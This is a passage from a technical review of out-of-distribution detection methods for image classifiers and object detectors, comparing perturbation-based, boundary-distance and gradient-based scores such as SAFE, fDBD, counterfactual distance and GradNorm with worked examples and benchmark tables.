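Bergna and Thomas also ran a version in which the OOD images for training and testing came from the same dataset. The plain Mahalanobis detector then reached 98.3% on house numbers with the same DenseNet, against 99.9% with the probes. So most of the difference on house numbers came from the training data. (For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the plain Mahalanobis figures are identical in both experiments, which suggests a copying mistake.)

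This version also shows how well training on iSUN transfers. For Mahalanobis with the probes, training on iSUN instead of matching OOD images raised the four-network average FPR95 from 1.2% to 1.5% on resized LSUN, from about 1.7% to 10.4% on house numbers, and from 13.2% to 22.9% on cropped LSUN. These FPR95s are still low compared with MSP's, but a developer should expect increases like those on house numbers and cropped LSUN, because real novel inputs are unlikely to share a processing flaw with the training outliers.

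### SAFE: perturbed images in place of outliers

A second classifier needs examples of both in-distribution and OOD inputs, but the OOD examples do not have to be real OOD data. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) uses adversarially perturbed copies of the training images instead. Its frozen network is an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and labels each one. The second classifier is meant to spot boxes around objects of unknown classes.

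Before deployment, SAFE works as follows:

1. Run the frozen object detector on a training image and keep its predicted boxes.
2. Perturb the image with FGSM, which raises the detector's loss.
3. For each box, extract features from four chosen layers, once from the clean image and once from the perturbed one, and join the four layers' features into one vector.
4. Train a small three-layer network to distinguish clean vectors from perturbed ones.

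When a new photograph arrives, the small network scores the vector for each box. SAFE uses perturbation only to create training examples, so it can score the new photograph without perturbing it or computing gradients.

The method depends on perturbed familiar objects and unperturbed novel ones having similar effects on the features. Wilson and colleagues choose layers where they expect this. A useful feature extractor $f$ should satisfy

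$$L_1 \lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(x^*) \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x^* \rVert$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $x^*$. The lower bound, called sensitivity, prevents different inputs from ending up with the same features. Earlier work suggests that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help to preserve sensitivity even without special training. Batch normalisation, which usually follows a convolutional layer, subtracts the training mean of each activation and divides by its training standard deviation. Novel inputs have different statistics, so they can produce abnormally large values. If an activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on training images, a novel object that produces 8 gets a normalised value of 6. The ResNet-50 inside the object detector has four layers that combine a residual convolution with batch normalisation, and SAFE uses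 those.

The tests used detectors for everyday objects (PASCAL-VOC) and driving scenes (BDD100K). The OOD images came from OpenImages and MS-COCO and excluded the known classes. The strongest earlier method was VOS, which retrains the object detector with artificial outliers. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC for a ResNet-50.

| Known classes / OOD images | MSP | KNN | VOS | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
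| PASCAL-VOC / OpenImages | 73.1 / 81.9 | 55.7 / 85.1 | 51.3 / 85.2 | 20.1 / 92.3 |
| PASCAL-VOC / MS-COCO | 71.0 / 83.5 | 54.5 / 86.1 | 47.5 / 88.7 | 47.4 / 80.3 |
| BDD100K / OpenImages | 79.0 / 77.4 | 44.5 / 88.4 | 35.5 / 88.5 | 16.0 / 94.6 |
| BDD100K / MS-COCO | 80.9 / 75.9 | 47.3 / 87.5 | 44.3 / 86.9 | 32.6 / 89.0 |

These are large improvements for a detector that doesn't change the network and is trained without outliers. SAFE did even better with another network, RegNetX4.0, where its FPR95 for PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages was 17.7%, compared with 48.3% for VOS.

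The exception is PASCAL-VOC against MS-COCO on the ResNet-50, where SAFE had a lower AUROC than MSP despite a much better FPR95. The two figures imply that SAFE confidently rejected about half the novel objects and could hardly separate the rest from familiar ones. Among the 47% it accepted, a novel object scored as less familiar than a random known one only about 60% of the time. This would be expected if some novel objects disturb the features as a perturbation does and others leave them looking normal. Wilson and colleagues show one such failure, in which the object detector labelled parts of an aeroplane as a car and a truck and SAFE accepted both boxes.

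The ablation separates the effect of choosing layers from the effect of training on perturbed images. For PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages, the small network had an FPR95 of 26.7% with all 60 convolutional layers and 20.1% with the chosen four. Using all 60 was already far better than VOS, so most of the improvement over VOS doesn't depend on the theory about layers. On MS-COCO, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

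The perturbation size $\varepsilon$ matters more. If it is too small, the small network can't distinguish perturbed features from clean ones, and if it is too large, the perturbation destroys the content of the image. On the ResNet-50, values from 4 to 8 worked well for both sets of known classes. But Wilson and colleagues found this range by measuring detection on the OOD test sets, and they used 1 for RegNetX4.0. A developer with a new network and no OOD images would therefore have no clear rule for choosing $\varepsilon$.

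More recently, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) also alters synthetic outliers adversarially and uses them to regularise a classifier's energy. The method trains the classifier itself on these outliers, so it does not apply to a frozen one.

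## Distance to the decision boundary of each class

The detectors described so far fix the size of a perturbation and measure the network's response. A detector can instead measure how large a perturbation is needed to change the predicted class to $c$. Novel inputs are usually expected to need a smaller perturbation, because they tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes.

### The smallest change that produces a given class

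For an image $x$ and any class $c$ other than the predicted one, the distance is

$$d(x,c) = \min\bigl\{\lVert\delta\rVert : F(x+\delta) = c\bigr\}$$

where $F$ gives the predicted label. Computing such distances exactly is intractable for deep networks, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. An attack can find a perturbation that works, but a smaller one may exist, so its size is only an upper bound. The perturbations that adversarial profiles store for pairs of classes are cruder still, since each has to work on many images.

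The problem is much easier if the perturbation changes the features instead of the pixels. For a feature vector $h$, the distance becomes

$$D(h,c) = \min\bigl\{\lVert h'-h\rVert : \text{the last layer labels } h' \text{ as } c\bigr\}$$

Only the last layer matters now, and it is linear, with $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The predicted class $\hat y$ leads $c$ by $z_{\hat y} - z_c$. Adding $\eta$ to the features changes this lead by $(w_{\hat y} - w_c)\cdot\eta$. For a change of a given length, the lead shrinks most when $\eta$ points directly against $w_{\hat y} - w_c$, and it then shrinks by $\lVert w_{\hat y} - w_c\rVert$ per unit of length. The shortest change that brings the two classes level therefore has length

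$$\tilde D(h,c) = \frac{z_{\hat y} - z_c}{\lVert w_{\hat y} - w_c\rVert}$$

Suppose a network has two features and three classes, A, B and C, with weight vectors (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 2), and every $b_k$ is zero. The feature vector (3, 2) gives the logits 5, 2 and 1, so the network predicts A.

- A leads B by 3. The weight difference is (1, 0), which has length 1, so the distance is 3.
- A leads C by 4. The weight difference is (2, −1), which has length 2.24, so the distance is 1.79.

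C has the lowest logit but the nearest boundary. The margin, which compares only the top two logits, takes no account of this.

The formula can understate the distance because it compares $c$ only with the predicted class. Moving (3, 2) by 3 towards B gives (0, 2), where A and B both have a logit of 2 but C has a logit of 4. The nearest point where B's logit is at least as high as those of A and C is (0, 0), which is 3.61 from (3, 2).

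In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2024) prove that the formula never exceeds the true distance and is exact for the nearest boundary. It never exceeds the true distance because the region where $c$ scores higher than every other class lies inside the region where $c$ scores higher than the predicted class, and the larger region can't be further away. It is exact for the nearest boundary because the straight path there crosses no other boundary, so no third class can have the highest score at the end of the path. In the example, the path to C ends at (1.4, 2.8), where A and C tie at 4.2 and B scores 2.8.

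To check the formula for the other classes, Liu and Qin ran a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on the features of a CIFAR-10 network. The attack's upper bound on the distance was within 1.5% of the formula's lower bound. The attack took 992 milliseconds per image and class. The formula added no measurable time, because the network already computes the logits and the lengths of the weight differences never change.

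### How fDBD turns distances into a score

Liu and Qin's detector, fDBD, averages the distances to all the other classes and divides by the distance from the mean training feature vector $\mu$:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \ne \hat y} \frac{\tilde D(h,c)}{\lVert h - \mu\rVert}$$

A low score marks the image as novel. The formula has no settings to tune.

Liu and Qin average the distances because detection improved on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as they included more boundaries, starting from the nearest. This may not hold when there are very many classes. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of score to detect wrong answers from a language model, treating each possible next token as a class. Averaging over the 1,000 likeliest alternatives gave an AUROC of 69.2%, slightly better than the 68.2% from averaging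 over the whole vocabulary.

The average distance is closely related to ODIN's score. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, every distance is a logit difference divided by the same constant, so the average distance is proportional to the average lead of the top logit. ODIN's softmax score measures this same lead at a high temperature. The main new step in fDBD is therefore the division by $\lVert h-\mu\rVert$.

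Dividing helps because distances to boundaries grow as features move away from the mean, for both familiar and novel images. For example, if the mean is (0, 0) in the earlier three-class network, a familiar image might have the features (3, 2) and a novel one (5, 8). The novel image's logits would then be 13, 8 and 11.

| | Distance to B | Distance to C | Average | Distance from mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
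| Familiar, (3, 2) | 3.00 | 1.79 | 2.39 | 3.61 | 0.66 |
| Novel, (5, 8) | 5.00 | 0.89 | 2.95 | 9.43 | 0.31 |

The average alone ranks the novel image as more familiar, and dividing by the distance from the mean corrects this. Liu and Qin saw the same effect in real features. When they compared images equally far from the mean, in-distribution and OOD images overlapped less.

In their ablation on ImageNet, the division raised AUROC, averaged over four OOD sets, from 86.5% for the average distance alone to 89.3%. Energy, which is computed from the logits, had 86.2% on the same network, so distance to the boundaries was hardly better without the division. The distance from the mean was almost useless by itself, at 51.8%.

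Liu and Qin also offer a theoretical argument, which assumes that the features of each class scatter evenly around a class mean, that the class means form a symmetric pattern, and that novel features lie more than two standard deviations from every class mean. They then prove that, among features at the same moderate distance from the overall mean, the in-distribution ones are on average further from the nearest boundary. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. In a symmetric arrangement, the directions of the class means are the ones furthest from any boundary, and the proof assumes that novel features lie away from the class means. It does not cover a near-OOD image whose features land in the middle of a known class.

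### What fDBD achieves

Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent, averaged over four OOD sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.1 / 60.8 | 82.0 / 67.0 |
| Energy | 91.8 / 44.9 | 86.2 / 58.4 |
| ViM | 94.1 / 32.2 | 85.9 / 62.9 |
| KNN | 94.2 / 33.7 | 85.0 / 54.0 |
| fDBD | 94.2 / 31.1 | 89.3 / 51.2 |

On CIFAR-10, fDBD performed about as well as the best feature-based scores and was faster. The network took 0.53 milliseconds per image with or without fDBD, compared with 1.95 for KNN, which searches the training features. On ImageNet, fDBD had the best averages, but KNN was far better on textures, with an FPR95 of 11.8% against 37.5%. fDBD lost its advantage over energy when both used SCALE, the rescaling method that AdaSCALE builds on, with an FPR95 of 20.9% against 20.0% for energy.

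*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) points out that the score works best when the network separates its classes cleanly. Liu and Qin's results fit this. On networks trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of each class together, fDBD's FPR95 was 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and 37.8% on ImageNet. Mild noise, blur and similar corruptions of the in-distribution images lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 90.9%.

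All these OOD sets show house numbers, scenes, textures or, for ImageNet, plants and animals from outside its classes, so they provide little evidence about near-OOD detection. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on OOD sets, which they sorted into near, mid and far with a separate image-text model. On a convolutional network, fDBD was among the best scores for mid and far sets, but energy and the largest logit most consistently did best on near sets. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the best scores measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct the features.

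### Counterfactual distance

A counterfactual is a changed input that the classifier assigns to a different class. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, keep fDBD's average and its division by the distance from the mean, but replace the formula for each distance with a search:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \ne \hat y} \frac{\lVert \mathrm{CF}(h,c) - h\rVert}{\lVert h - \mu\rVert}$$

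Here $\mathrm{CF}(h,c)$ is a feature vector that the last layer assigns to class $c$. They also define a pixel version, but report benchmark results only for features.

Two methods search for the counterfactual. NNCE (nearest-neighbour counterfactual explainer) takes the nearest training example that the network puts in the other class. NICE (nearest instance counterfactual explanations) starts from the test vector and copies individual values from that neighbour until the class changes, which usually gives a closer counterfactual.

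In the three-class network, suppose the nearest training example of class C is (0, 4). NNCE returns this point, at a distance of 3.61 from (3, 2). NICE can copy only the first value, which gives (0, 2). The network labels this point C, and its distance from (3, 2) is 3. The true distance to the boundary is 1.79.

Stoica and colleagues ran all the detectors on ResNet-18 networks from OpenOOD. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, both in percent and averaged over four OOD sets.

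| Known classes | KNN | fDBD | Counterfactual, NICE | Counterfactual, NNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.07 / 24.07 | 93.16 / 23.81 | 93.50 / 25.80 | 91.26 / 29.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.90 / 53.33 | 81.95 / 51.42 | 95.28 / 22.30 | 97.05 / 13.79 |
| ImageNet-200 | 89.08 / 38.95 | 90.21 / 35.01 | not tested | 92.55 / 33.55 |

The paper lists KNN's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 as 89.24%, but the four results beside it average about 93.07%, so this report uses 93.07%. With that average, KNN, fDBD and NICE are practically tied on CIFAR-10.

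On CIFAR-100, NNCE detected house numbers with an AUROC of 99.99%, while none of the eight baselines exceeded 84.5%. Such a large improvement from changing how one distance is measured needs independent replication.

NNCE's lead on ImageNet-200 is small and uneven. It accepted 1.55% of the images from OpenImage-O, while fDBD accepted 27.20%. On each of the other three sets, NNCE had a worse FPR95 than fDBD but a slightly better AUROC.

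The OOD sets are again mostly far-OOD. For CIFAR they are house numbers, textures, Places365 and iSUN, the set with the resizing artefacts. The only near-OOD set is SSB-hard, used for ImageNet-200. On it, NNCE had a slightly higher AUROC (80.60%) than fDBD (80.49%) and MSP (80.32%), but a worse FPR95 (73.61%, against 66.66% for fDBD and 66.09% for MSP). The most striking result was on CIFAR-100, where the OOD sets included no similar photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10.

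### What the search adds to the formula

Stoica and colleagues argue that counterfactuals measure the distance to the boundary more accurately than fDBD does. This could be true for pixels, where no formula exists, but it is hard to accept for features, because the last layer is linear and Liu and Qin's formula came within 1.5% of the true distance in their check. A nearest-neighbour search can only overestimate the distance, since the counterfactual it finds lies beyond the boundary and often off to one side. Stoica and colleagues call the resulting distance "coarser" than a more optimised search would give.

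Their figures are also evidence against accuracy as the explanation. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the average score was 0.14 with NICE and 0.32 with NNCE. Both methods return valid counterfactuals, so the true average is at most 0.14, and NNCE overstates it by a factor of more than two. Yet NNCE was the better detector on CIFAR-100.

They suggest that the extra boundaries might explain the improvement on CIFAR-100, but their runtime experiment makes this unlikely. When they used the 25 most likely classes instead of all of them, FPR95 rose only from 13.79% to 14.93%. ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 but showed a far smaller gain.

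A more plausible source is the training data. The formula depends only on the last layer's weights and the mean feature vector, while the search also depends on where individual training examples lie. If that is the source, the counterfactual score is partly a distance to training data, like KNN's. It can't be the same information, though, because KNN did no better than fDBD on CIFAR-100. KNN marks an image as novel if it is far from the training examples, whereas the counterfactual score marks it as novel if it is close to examples of the other classes, relative to its distance from the mean. With NNCE, the average score was 0.19 for house numbers and 0.32 for CIFAR-10 images.

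Replacing each neighbour with the average feature vector of its class would be a useful control. If detection stayed as good, the positions of individual examples would not matter. Stoica and colleagues do not report this test.

The search also requires storing the training features. With NNCE, it took 8.74 milliseconds per image for CIFAR-100 on a 28-core processor, or 2.24 with 25 classes. Liu and Qin measured their 0.53 milliseconds on a graphics card, so the times are not directly comparable. But the neighbours help to explain a decision. In one demonstration, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3, and the search showed that the 8's features were closer to those of a training 2 than to those of any 3.

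### Counting the steps to another class

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) found in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* that natural ImageNet images needed very few gradient steps to reach a randomly chosen class. This is the reverse of what we would expect if familiar images lay far from the boundaries, since an attack should then need many steps to move them into another class.

They built a detector for adversarially altered images on this observation. It runs a targeted PGD attack on each input image and counts the steps until the label changes to the target. An untargeted version counts the steps to any other class. The detector treats an image as suspicious if the count is large, which is the opposite of fDBD's rule. It also adds random noise and rejects the image if the probabilities change too much.

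The two tests work together. Noise easily disturbs an ordinary adversarial image, as in Roth and colleagues' test. An attacker can make the image resist noise by pushing it deeper into the wrong class, but the image then needs more steps to leave that class. At a threshold that rejected 20% of clean ImageNet images, the combined detector caught at least 49% of the images from attackers who knew how it worked.

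Changing each pixel value by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough for the targeted attack to move most natural images to the chosen class. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affected the predictions. Natural images are therefore close to other classes, but only in rare directions that the attack finds using gradients.

CIFAR-10 is an exception. Its images tolerated noise of only 0.01, and Yu and colleagues argue that they lie relatively further from the boundaries because they have fewer pixels. The untargeted count also failed on CIFAR-10, because the network was so confident on clean images that changing their labels took too many steps. A step count therefore depends on the attack and the shape of the loss as well as on distance. The method is slow, taking about five seconds for a clean image. Yu and colleagues did not test it on OOD images.

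### Near in pixels, far in features

Yu and colleagues' result does not contradict Liu and Qin's, because one concerns pixels and the other features. The layers in between can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Suppose that a pixel change of length $r$ moves the features by at most $Lr$. If the nearest boundary is $D$ away in the features, then

$$\text{distance in pixels} \ge \frac{D}{L}$$

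When $L$ is large, this guarantees almost nothing. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning with the margin in place of $D$, and notes that the known numerical bounds on $L$ for standard networks are too loose to be useful.

The amplification can also differ between images, so the image whose features are further from the boundary can be the nearer one in pixels. Suppose a familiar image's features are 3 from the nearest boundary and a novel image's are 2. If a pixel change can move the familiar image's features towards the boundary 30 times as far as it moves the pixels, and the novel image's only 10 times as far, the familiar image is 0.1 from the boundary in pixels and the novel image is 0.2.

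Ngnawé and colleagues studied when ranking inputs by their distance to the boundary in the features gives the same order as ranking them by their distance in pixels. They compared the margin, as a stand-in for distance in the features, with the pixel distance found by a strong attack, on 32 networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. They suggest that the orders agree when the network stretches distances by roughly the same factor everywhere, at least in the directions that lead to a boundary. Limiting the stretching is not enough, because the factor could still vary below the limit.

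These measurements cover only robustly trained networks and in-distribution images. On an ordinary network, nearly every image is so close to a decision boundary in pixel space that differences in distance may mean little. Even for robust networks, it is unknown whether out-of-distribution images would rank the same by pixel distance as by feature distance, so fDBD's success with features doesn't guarantee that the smallest pixel perturbation would detect the same images.

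## What the response to a perturbation reveals

ODIN relies on a perturbation raising confidence more for familiar images than for novel ones, while PRO relies on a perturbation lowering it more for novel images. To judge which detector suits a given network, a developer needs to know why familiar and novel images respond differently. The three main explanations are flatness, class features and redundancy.

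According to the flatness explanation, training smooths the classifier's score around familiar images. The network has learned from many similar images with the same label, so a small change to one of them should barely affect the output. Training does not constrain the output around novel images in this way. If this is right, a perturbation should change the score of a novel image more, up or down, than that of a familiar image, even when both start with the same confidence.

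The class-feature explanation predicts the opposite for some perturbations. Familiar images should respond more than novel ones to perturbations aimed at their assigned class, but not necessarily to random noise. A step that raises the "dog" logit works by strengthening the features the network uses to recognise dogs. A photograph of a dog contains many of these features, while a novel image labelled "dog" may contain only a few by accident. One possible mechanism is that in many networks a unit with a negative input outputs zero and passes no gradient. If an image activates few dog-related units, its pixels have few paths through which to affect the "dog" logit.

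Under the redundancy explanation, the response mostly reflects the confidence already visible in the clean output. Novel images tend to get lower-confidence predictions, which are easier to change. Novel and familiar images with the same clean logits should then respond alike, and the extra computation would not improve detection.

### Why confident images look stable

Redundancy follows partly from the softmax function. Let $R$ be the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all classes except $k$. Then $p_k = e^{z_k}/(e^{z_k}+R)$, and its slope in its own logit is

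$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_k} = \frac{e^{z_k}R}{(e^{z_k}+R)^2} = p_k(1-p_k)$$

The slope is about 0.01 at $p_k = 0.99$ and 0.21 at $p_k = 0.70$. Lowering the top logit by 0.5 reduces $p_k$ from 0.990 to 0.984 for the first image and from 0.70 to 0.59 for the second. The second drop is 18 times as large for the same change in the logit.

This difference does not help a detector. The log-odds of the predicted class,

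$$m = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = z_k - \log\sum_{j\ne k}e^{z_j},$$

rank images exactly as MSP does. If a perturbation lowers every image's log-odds by 0.5, the ranking stays the same, and so do AUROC and FPR95. A plot in which novel images lose more confidence is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation adds information.

Several of the observations that Chen and colleagues offer as evidence of flatness have this weakness. They found larger MSP shifts for novel images, but did not compare images with equal clean confidence. In their plots of a few images under random perturbations, MSP was generally more stable than energy. They suggest this is because energy has a subtler connection to the training loss, but MSP would look more stable anyway, because it levels off near 1 and energy does not. They also found that familiar images became less stable as the number of classes grew. Zhang and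 colleagues report that OpenOOD's standard networks classify 95% of test images correctly for CIFAR-10, but 77% for CIFAR-100 and 76% for ImageNet. Less accurate networks are usually less confident too, so their probabilities lie on a steeper part of the curve.

Saturation can't explain everything, though. PRO improved MSP's FPR95 on the default CIFAR-10 network, so the log-odds of different images must have shifted by different amounts. Even these differences could come from the clean logits. The gradient of the log-odds is

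$$\nabla_x m = \nabla_x z_k - \sum_{j\ne k} q_j \nabla_x z_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_k}$$

where $q_j$ is class $j$'s share of the remaining probability. Suppose that the gradients of different logits are at right angles and have length $g$. If one rival holds all the remaining probability, the gradient of $m$ has length $1.41g$. If nine rivals share it equally, the length is $1.05g$, because their gradients partly average out. Two images with the same MSP can thus respond differently for a reason that their clean logits already reveal.

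### Whether temperature reconciles ODIN with PRO

Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ changes the slope to $S_k(1-S_k)/T$, where $S_k$ is the temperature-scaled probability. At $T = 1000$ with ten classes, every $S_k$ is close to 0.1, so every image has a slope of about $0.09/T$. The softmax therefore no longer saturates, and ODIN's response depends almost entirely on how far the logits move.

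Both observations can therefore hold on the same network. Suppose a downward step lowers the log-odds of a familiar image by 0.9 and those of a novel image by 0.3. If the familiar image starts at a probability of 0.99 and the novel one at 0.70, the step lowers them to 0.976 and 0.634. The familiar image's log-odds fall three times as far, but the novel image loses almost five times as much probability.

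However, this does not explain why PRO improves detection. In the example, PRO would make detection worse, because another novel image with a probability of 0.985 and the same shift of 0.3 would end at 0.980 and overtake the familiar image. For PRO to help at $T = 1$, the log-odds of novel images must generally fall further than those of familiar images.

Part of the remaining conflict may come from the choice of score. At high temperature, ODIN uses the predicted class's average logit lead over all other classes, while the log-odds at $T = 1$ depend mostly on the classes with the next-highest logits. The same network could therefore have a steeper average lead for familiar images but steeper log-odds for novel ones.

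The effect of a perturbation also depends on the network. In *AdvProb*, a single upward step improved detection on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet but worsened it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using the same five OOD sets. Saturation can't cause this reversal, because it doesn't affect rankings. Architecture alone can't either, since the same step helped on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. If the steps were small enough for the first-order approximation to hold, familiar images had the steeper scores on some of these networks and novel images did on others, so neither flatness nor class features can be the dominant effect on all of them.

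Liang and colleagues came closest to separating the explanations. On their CIFAR-10 DenseNet, familiar images tended to have larger gradient norms than novel images with the same softmax score, at both $T = 1000$ and $T = 1$. This counts against the flatness explanation on that network. Saturation can't explain the difference either, because images with equal scores at $T = 1$ are equally saturated.

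But images with equal scores can have different logits. Liang and colleagues also found that, among images with the same average lead, the remaining logits were more spread out for CIFAR-10 images than for novel ones. The larger gradients may therefore reflect how the remaining probability was divided, as in the calculation above. Ruling this out would require comparing images whose logits all match.

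### Larger confidence shifts, smaller feature shifts

*AdvProb* reports two results that seem to contradict each other. Three of the six probes raise the predicted class's score or lower a competing one's, and these shifted confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. All six probes moved the features of familiar images less, measured by the average distance between the features before and after the perturbation. The confidence result supports the explanation based on class features, while the displacement result supports the one based on flatness.

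We measured the confidence curves on the DenseNet and the feature displacements on the ResNet-18. The DenseNet uses the weights released with ODIN, so its curves do not independently confirm Liang and colleagues' finding.

Both results could also hold on one network, because not every change in the features affects the prediction. In the three-class network from the discussion of boundary distances, the lead of class A over class B depends only on the first feature. Moving the features by (0, 2) leaves that lead unchanged, while moving them half as far, by (−1, 0), reduces it by 1. A perturbation might therefore move a novel image's features a long way in directions that hardly affect the predicted class. Regmi's AdaSCALE results are compatible with this, since the strongest features shifted more for novel ImageNet inputs but the shift was a poor detector by itself.

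In AdvProb's ablation on the ResNet-18, with resized LSUN as the OOD set, removing the clean confidence from the full set of values lowered AUROC by only 0.02 points. The responses evidently contain nearly all the useful information in the clean confidence. They also did much better than the clean confidence alone, so they contain other useful information too. This might come from the other clean logits or from the resizing artefacts that the training and test outliers share.

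### When stability adds nothing to the clean output

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied redundancy formally. They start with an inequality. Let $\gamma$ be the clean margin and $\Delta$ the change that a perturbation causes in the vector of logits. If the perturbation changes the predicted label, then

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

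To prove it, suppose the label changes from $a$ to $b$. Before the perturbation, $a$'s logit exceeded $b$'s by at least $\gamma$, and afterwards $b$'s is at least as large as $a$'s, so $\Delta_b - \Delta_a \ge \gamma$. For a given length of $\Delta$, this difference is largest when $b$'s logit rises by some amount $t$, $a$'s falls by $t$, and the others don't change. The difference is then $2t$ and the length is $\sqrt{2}\,t$, so the difference is always at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$.

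If a classifier outputs logits of 5, 2 and 1, the margin between the top two is 3. Lowering the first logit by 1.5 and raising the second by 1.5 produces a tie. This change has a Euclidean length of $3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.12, and no shorter change can alter the label. For any classifier, a perturbation, adversarial or not, must move the logits by at least the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to change the label.

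A label change therefore requires a small margin or a large displacement. The clean output already contains the margin, so label stability can add information only through the displacement. Kalita and Singh turn this into a redundancy condition. Write $Z$ for whether the prediction is correct, $z$ for the clean logits and $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_K$ for the displacements under $K$ perturbations. If

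$$(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_K) \perp Z \mid z,$$

meaning that correct and incorrect predictions with the same clean logits move in statistically the same way, then no score that uses the responses can have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the clean logits alone. The proof doesn't depend on what $Z$ stands for, so the condition applies equally if $Z$ records whether an image is familiar or novel. But MSP is not necessarily the best score based on the logits. A response could improve on MSP merely by capturing something in the logits that MSP ignores.

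The experiments used six mild image changes: a two-degree rotation, a 10% increase in brightness, a 10% increase in contrast, faint random noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of altered copies that keep the original label, and one minus the mean change in confidence.

To test the redundancy condition, Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by margin and checked whether displacement separated correct from incorrect predictions within each group. The average AUROC over 84 runs was 51.5%, close to chance, and only 37 runs exceeded 50%. Adding displacement and label stability to a model that already used the margin raised AUROC by 0.3 points. For convolutional networks with frozen ImageNet features, the full consistency score detected errors with an AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for MSP.

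When noise made the network overconfident, however, consistency detected errors better than the margin did, by 5 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise. Blur was the most useful single change, probably because it removes some of the noise and so exposes predictions that depended on it. Consistency also helped on adversarial inputs, which likewise make the clean output misleading. Under noise, a model that combined consistency with confidence gained 13 points when trained on labelled examples of the same corruption, but only 0.9 points when trained on clean images alone.

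Kalita and Singh also tested OOD detection with 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using three samples of images for each. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.0 | 85.3 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Consistency, noise only | 91.0 | 84.6 |
| Label stability, all six changes | 68.4 | 72.5 |
| Feature shift, all six changes | 76.8 | 81.1 |

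The full consistency score was worse than MSP on both OOD sets. Noise alone beat MSP on house numbers in 39 of 42 runs, which Kalita and Singh had not predicted. Because noise alone was one of several scores they tried and did not beat MSP on CIFAR-100, the result needs confirmation on other OOD sets. The feature shifts separated familiar from novel images much better than chance, as AdvProb's displacement results would suggest, but less well than MSP.

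These results are only indirect evidence about ODIN and PRO. Kalita and Singh's image changes do not use gradients, and an adversarial step may expose differences that slight blur or rotation misses. Stronger changes did not help, since error detection on the CIFAR-10 networks fell from 90.3% at the mildest setting to 75.5% at the strongest, but those changes were not adversarial either. More importantly, the comparison at equal margins involved misclassified images rather than novel ones. A misclassified photograph of a dog still comes from the same source as the training images, so training might flatten the score around it as much as around a correctly classified dog, while leaving the score around a novel image steep.

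### Scores based on gradients

To first order, ODIN's effect on the log score is the step size times the norm of the input gradient, so a detector could skip the perturbation and use a gradient norm directly. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) proposes such a score, GradNorm, but takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels. GradNorm measures how strongly small changes in the weights would affect the divergence between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution over the classes.

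The best version uses only the last layer, where $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$ and $h$ is the feature vector. The derivative of $D$ with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/C$, so its gradient with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - 1/C)\,h$. Adding up the absolute values gives

$$\mathrm{GradNorm}(x) = \lVert h\rVert_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C}\Bigl|p_k-\frac{1}{C}\Bigr|$$

A high score marks the image as familiar. In the three-class network, the familiar image has features (3, 2) and probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Its feature size is 5 and the sum is 1.21, so it scores 6.0. Computing the score takes one forward pass and no backpropagation.

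On an ImageNet network, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.7% across four OOD sets, compared with 71.0% for energy and 73.0% for ODIN. Huang and colleagues found that both factors contributed, since FPR95 was 71.0% with feature size alone and 73.2% with the sum alone.

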